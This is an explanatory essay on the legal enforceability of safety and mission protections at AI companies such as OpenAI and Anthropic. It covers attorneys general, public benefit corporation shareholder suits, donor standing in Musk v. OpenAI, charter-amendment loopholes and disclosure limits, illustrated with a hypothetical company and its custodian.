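Suppose Ashby insists on the full six weeks and withholds its consent, and Dunmore launches in March anyway. The veto then matters only if someone with standing (the legal right to bring a case) sues in time. Dunmore could avoid a lawsuit by changing its charter in February so it no longer needs Ashby's consent.

### Attorneys general

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so US states give enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

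This authority reaches OpenAI's business through the foundation that controls it. Not For Private Gain explains that an attorney general could intervene if the foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Under the 2025 agreements, senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give the states 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the foundation's rights over the company. The states can hire experts to examine such a transaction at OpenAI's expense.

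Three weeks may be long enough to ask a court to block a transaction, but a full investigation takes far longer. Delaware's review of the restructuring lasted more than a year, even with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. That would be too slow for an attorney general examining a model launch. She would also have to show that the foundation's directors had neglected their duties, which is harder than showing that they had misjudged a risk.

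An attorney general who can enforce an agreement can usually also agree to loosen it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Reiter about mission guardians. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the states to modify the 2025 agreement.

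No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general have no comparable power over its board. Not For Private Gain made the same point about OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. If the company had then grossly disregarded its mission, only shareholders could have acted.

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Section 367 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, they need to own 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

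Anthropic's flotation therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. A 2% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $30 billion, but a $2 million stake is only about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Many pension funds could meet the $2 million threshold, and so could a group of small investors.

Shareholders can ask the court to declare that the directors failed to balance the required interests, or to block a decision the directors reached improperly. They are much less likely to make directors pay damages. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for faults less serious than bad faith or disloyalty. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance does not by itself count as either, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Any money shareholders win by suing on the company's behalf goes to the company, not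 to the people its product harmed.

The law also relies on shareholders to enforce a duty that may reduce their returns. A charity or a worried employee might buy enough shares to sue over safety, but most investors have more reason to complain that directors were too cautious.

#### What the balancing duty compels

Anthropic tells investors in its October 2026 filing that it is "required to balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public benefit. Anthropic's earlier explanation, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says the same law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests and gives them "legal latitude". The two descriptions are compatible because the law requires directors to consider all three interests but does not specify how much weight to give each.

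Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Suppose a new model would speed up vaccine research but also help hackers. After reading the test results and discussing both effects, the directors could launch the model because faster vaccines benefit humanity, or wait because cyberattacks would harm humanity. A court would probably uphold either decision. Shareholders would have a better case if the directors never looked at the test results, or if one of them stood to gain personally from the launch.

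ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the effect of the legal form with the sale of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to that concern, but they could also have accepted the offer.

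A company can also rewrite its stated benefit. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation described that benefit as AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions adopted the current wording, which probably gives directors a stronger basis for considering catastrophic risks. But a court could hardly use either version to decide whether a model needs another month of testing.

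### Parties to a contract or trust

The parties to a contract can enforce it, but outsiders generally can only if the parties meant to give them that right. At Ben & Jerry's, the right to enforce the clauses on the social mission belonged to a company that Unilever owned.

Even a custodian that can sue may not get a useful remedy. If Dunmore breaks its promise to wait, ordinary damages would be tiny, because strangers bear the harm and Ashby loses almost no money. Ashby therefore needs a court order that stops the launch, and the contract should record Dunmore's agreement that money would not be an adequate remedy. Courts do not have to accept such a clause, but it helps when a judge has only days to decide.

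Anthropic and certain large shareholders can sue a negligent trustee. If the company ignored the trustees' choice of directors, the trustees could presumably ask a court to uphold it, because they hold the company's Class T share.

### Donors and the public

Donors often have fewer rights than they expect. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company. A gift for a specific purpose, unlike one for a charity's general purposes, can create a charitable trust that obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose.

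Members of the public usually have no standing to enforce the arrangement, because courts fear that charities would spend their money defending lawsuits from anyone who disliked a decision. Someone injured by Dunmore's model can sue for the injury, but only after it has happened, and the claim would be for compensation rather than changes to how the company is run.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the main test so far of whether a donor can hold an AI developer to its nonprofit origins. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit they had no right to), and Microsoft of helping them breach their duties. He wanted Altman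 off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and damages that The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) puts at $134 billion.

#### Whether Musk could sue

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could sue only as a donor. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial because it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. She had indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if one did.

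Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman* sets out who may enforce a charitable trust in California. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because one official could not realistically police every charity. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue as the person who had allegedly created the trust.

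OpenAI objected that Musk had paid largely through donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund owns the money once the donor has paid it in, and the donor can only recommend where it should go. The judge rejected the objection because many donors use these funds and otherwise couldn't enforce conditions on their gifts. She left the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions for trial.

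#### The evidence

The order also describes how OpenAI's founders discussed their promises. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (He seems to have used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

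OpenAI formed a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and transferred to it all its employees and "substantially all" the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The cap on investors' returns was above $250 billion. The order contains no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

Other evidence helped OpenAI. Musk had himself suggested attaching it to his car company, Tesla. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not respond to either. Musk also testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that the others were swindling him.

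#### The verdict

Musk's charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI went to an advisory jury. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

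Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The period started when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong, so his suit was on time only if that happened no earlier than August 2021. Musk said OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit form so gradually that he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023.

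The jury did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to the University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal will probably turn on a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. An appeal could therefore succeed without settling what legal force a nonprofit's promises to its donors have.

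The January ruling on standing helps donors who attach specific conditions to their gifts, although other courts do not have to follow it. The verdict shows that these donors can still lose when the change is gradual. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have faced a nonprofit that still controlled its subsidiary and described the profit cap as a safeguard. The jury thought that a suit brought in 2024, when the change was obvious, came too late. A donor to Ashby could reduce this problem with a written agreement that lists the forbidden steps, requires notice of each one and treats each as a separate breach.

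Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, because he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. Few people without a commercial interest could have paid for such a case.

### Lawful ways to remove a protection

A company can often end a protection without breaking any rule. The table lists the main ways to do this and a clause that would block each one.

| Route | How the protection ends | Clause that blocks it |
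|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The board and shareholders delete the custodian's power | The custodian must consent in writing, including to any change in this rule |
| Merger | The merged company's charter replaces the old one | The consent rule covers changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" |
| Change of legal form | The company stops being a public benefit corporation | The change needs the custodian's consent or a very large majority |
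| Move to another state | A different law governs the company | The custodian must approve any move |
| Transfer of assets | Staff, models and patents go to a company the custodian does not control | Consent covers sales, licences and transfers to affiliates |
| Replacement of the custodian's members | Friendlier people exercise the same powers | The company cannot alter eligibility rules, and an outside body fills vacancies |

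In Delaware, a charter amendment normally needs a proposal from the board and a majority of shareholders' votes. Holders of a class of shares also vote separately on a change that would harm that class's special rights. Since 2020, an ordinary majority has usually been enough to turn a public benefit corporation into a conventional company, where previously it took two-thirds. The software company Veeva Systems became a public benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it listed as a conventional company, as ABC News notes.

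Anthropic's founders have enough general votes to pass an ordinary charter amendment, but the board must propose it first, and the trust elects most of the board when all the seats are full. The trust's right to appoint directors therefore gives some protection against a charter amendment, provided those directors stay united. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. However, founders and employees together may be able to override the trust's own powers.

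A veto over charter amendments may not cover changes made by merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their shares, because their charter clause expressly covered changes made by merger. In an earlier Delaware case, shareholders whose clause lacked those words had no such vote. If Dunmore's charter required Ashby's consent only for "amendments", Dunmore might be able to avoid the veto by merging with its own subsidiary and adopting that company's charter.

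OpenAI's 2019 transfer shows how much assets matter. The nonprofit kept its mission and legal control, but its work and staff moved to a company built to pay investors. The nonprofit's control of that company became the main protection, and five years later OpenAI proposed giving up that control.

Some promises are easy to drop because they were never in a binding document. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and in November 2025 it was not. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino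 that this made little difference, because the states still require the foundation to focus on safety and security.

### What outsiders can check

A shareholder or attorney general cannot enforce a clause without knowing it exists. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies "are not required" to publish much. US nonprofits must file a public annual return, but Willison notes that public benefit corporations do not have to. Delaware requires them to report on their public benefit at least every two years, but only to their shareholders.

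Before Anthropic listed, outsiders had to piece its rules together. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes obtaining successive versions of the certificate from the State of Delaware. These revealed more about the votes that governed changes to the trust, but readers still could not see the trust agreement.

The 2026 filing gives a much fuller account of share classes and votes, and Anthropic can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. As a listed company, it must also disclose charter amendments promptly, usually within four business days if it has not already put them to shareholders in a public document. But the filing leaves basic safety questions open. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

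OpenAI's agreements with the states are public, but the document that defines its safety committee's authority is not. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many extra shares the foundation might receive or the details of the remaining profit caps. The states can question executives about these matters in private, which helps with enforcement, but the public cannot tell whether an attorney general has found a problem and let it pass.

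Musk missed the time limit for suing. He said he had not known the important details, but the jury decided that he had known enough, or could have found out enough, to sue earlier. A custodian or donor who waits for complete documents before suing may also miss the limit.

### A custodian nobody can remove

The clauses that protect a good custodian from the company also protect a bad one. Fried describes Ben & Jerry's independent directors as people who could do what they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the 2021 dispute over sales in the West Bank, and that US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. It is hard to know how much of the fall the directors caused, since share prices move for many reasons. Magnum later used new eligibility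 rules to force several of the directors out, so they were less secure than Fried suggests.

Fried argues more broadly that a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors nobody has met. Suppose Ashby's self-appointed board has a 3 percent chance each year of becoming seriously unreasonable or negligent, and never recovers once it does. The chance of this happening within 20 years is about 46 percent. The 3 percent is invented, but even a small yearly risk becomes large over time when nobody can correct a mistake.

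The investors' kill switch he favours would restrain a custodian that blocks too much, but it would do little about one that approves everything, because investors would have no reason to complain. A custodian may be more likely to be too lax than too strict, since its members avoid conflict with a company they deal with every week, and outsiders may not notice until something goes wrong.

Fixed terms help with both problems. Reuters' trustees serve for at most nine years, so each eventually leaves without anyone having to prove misconduct. Dunmore's charter could also let a court remove an Ashby director for serious neglect or abuse of power if shareholders or an attorney general ask it to. Any existing veto should stay in force until the court rules, so that Dunmore can't use a removal case to get around the veto and launch. The court might take months, so the charter would also need a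 time limit on each veto, after which Ashby would have to show new evidence to renew it.
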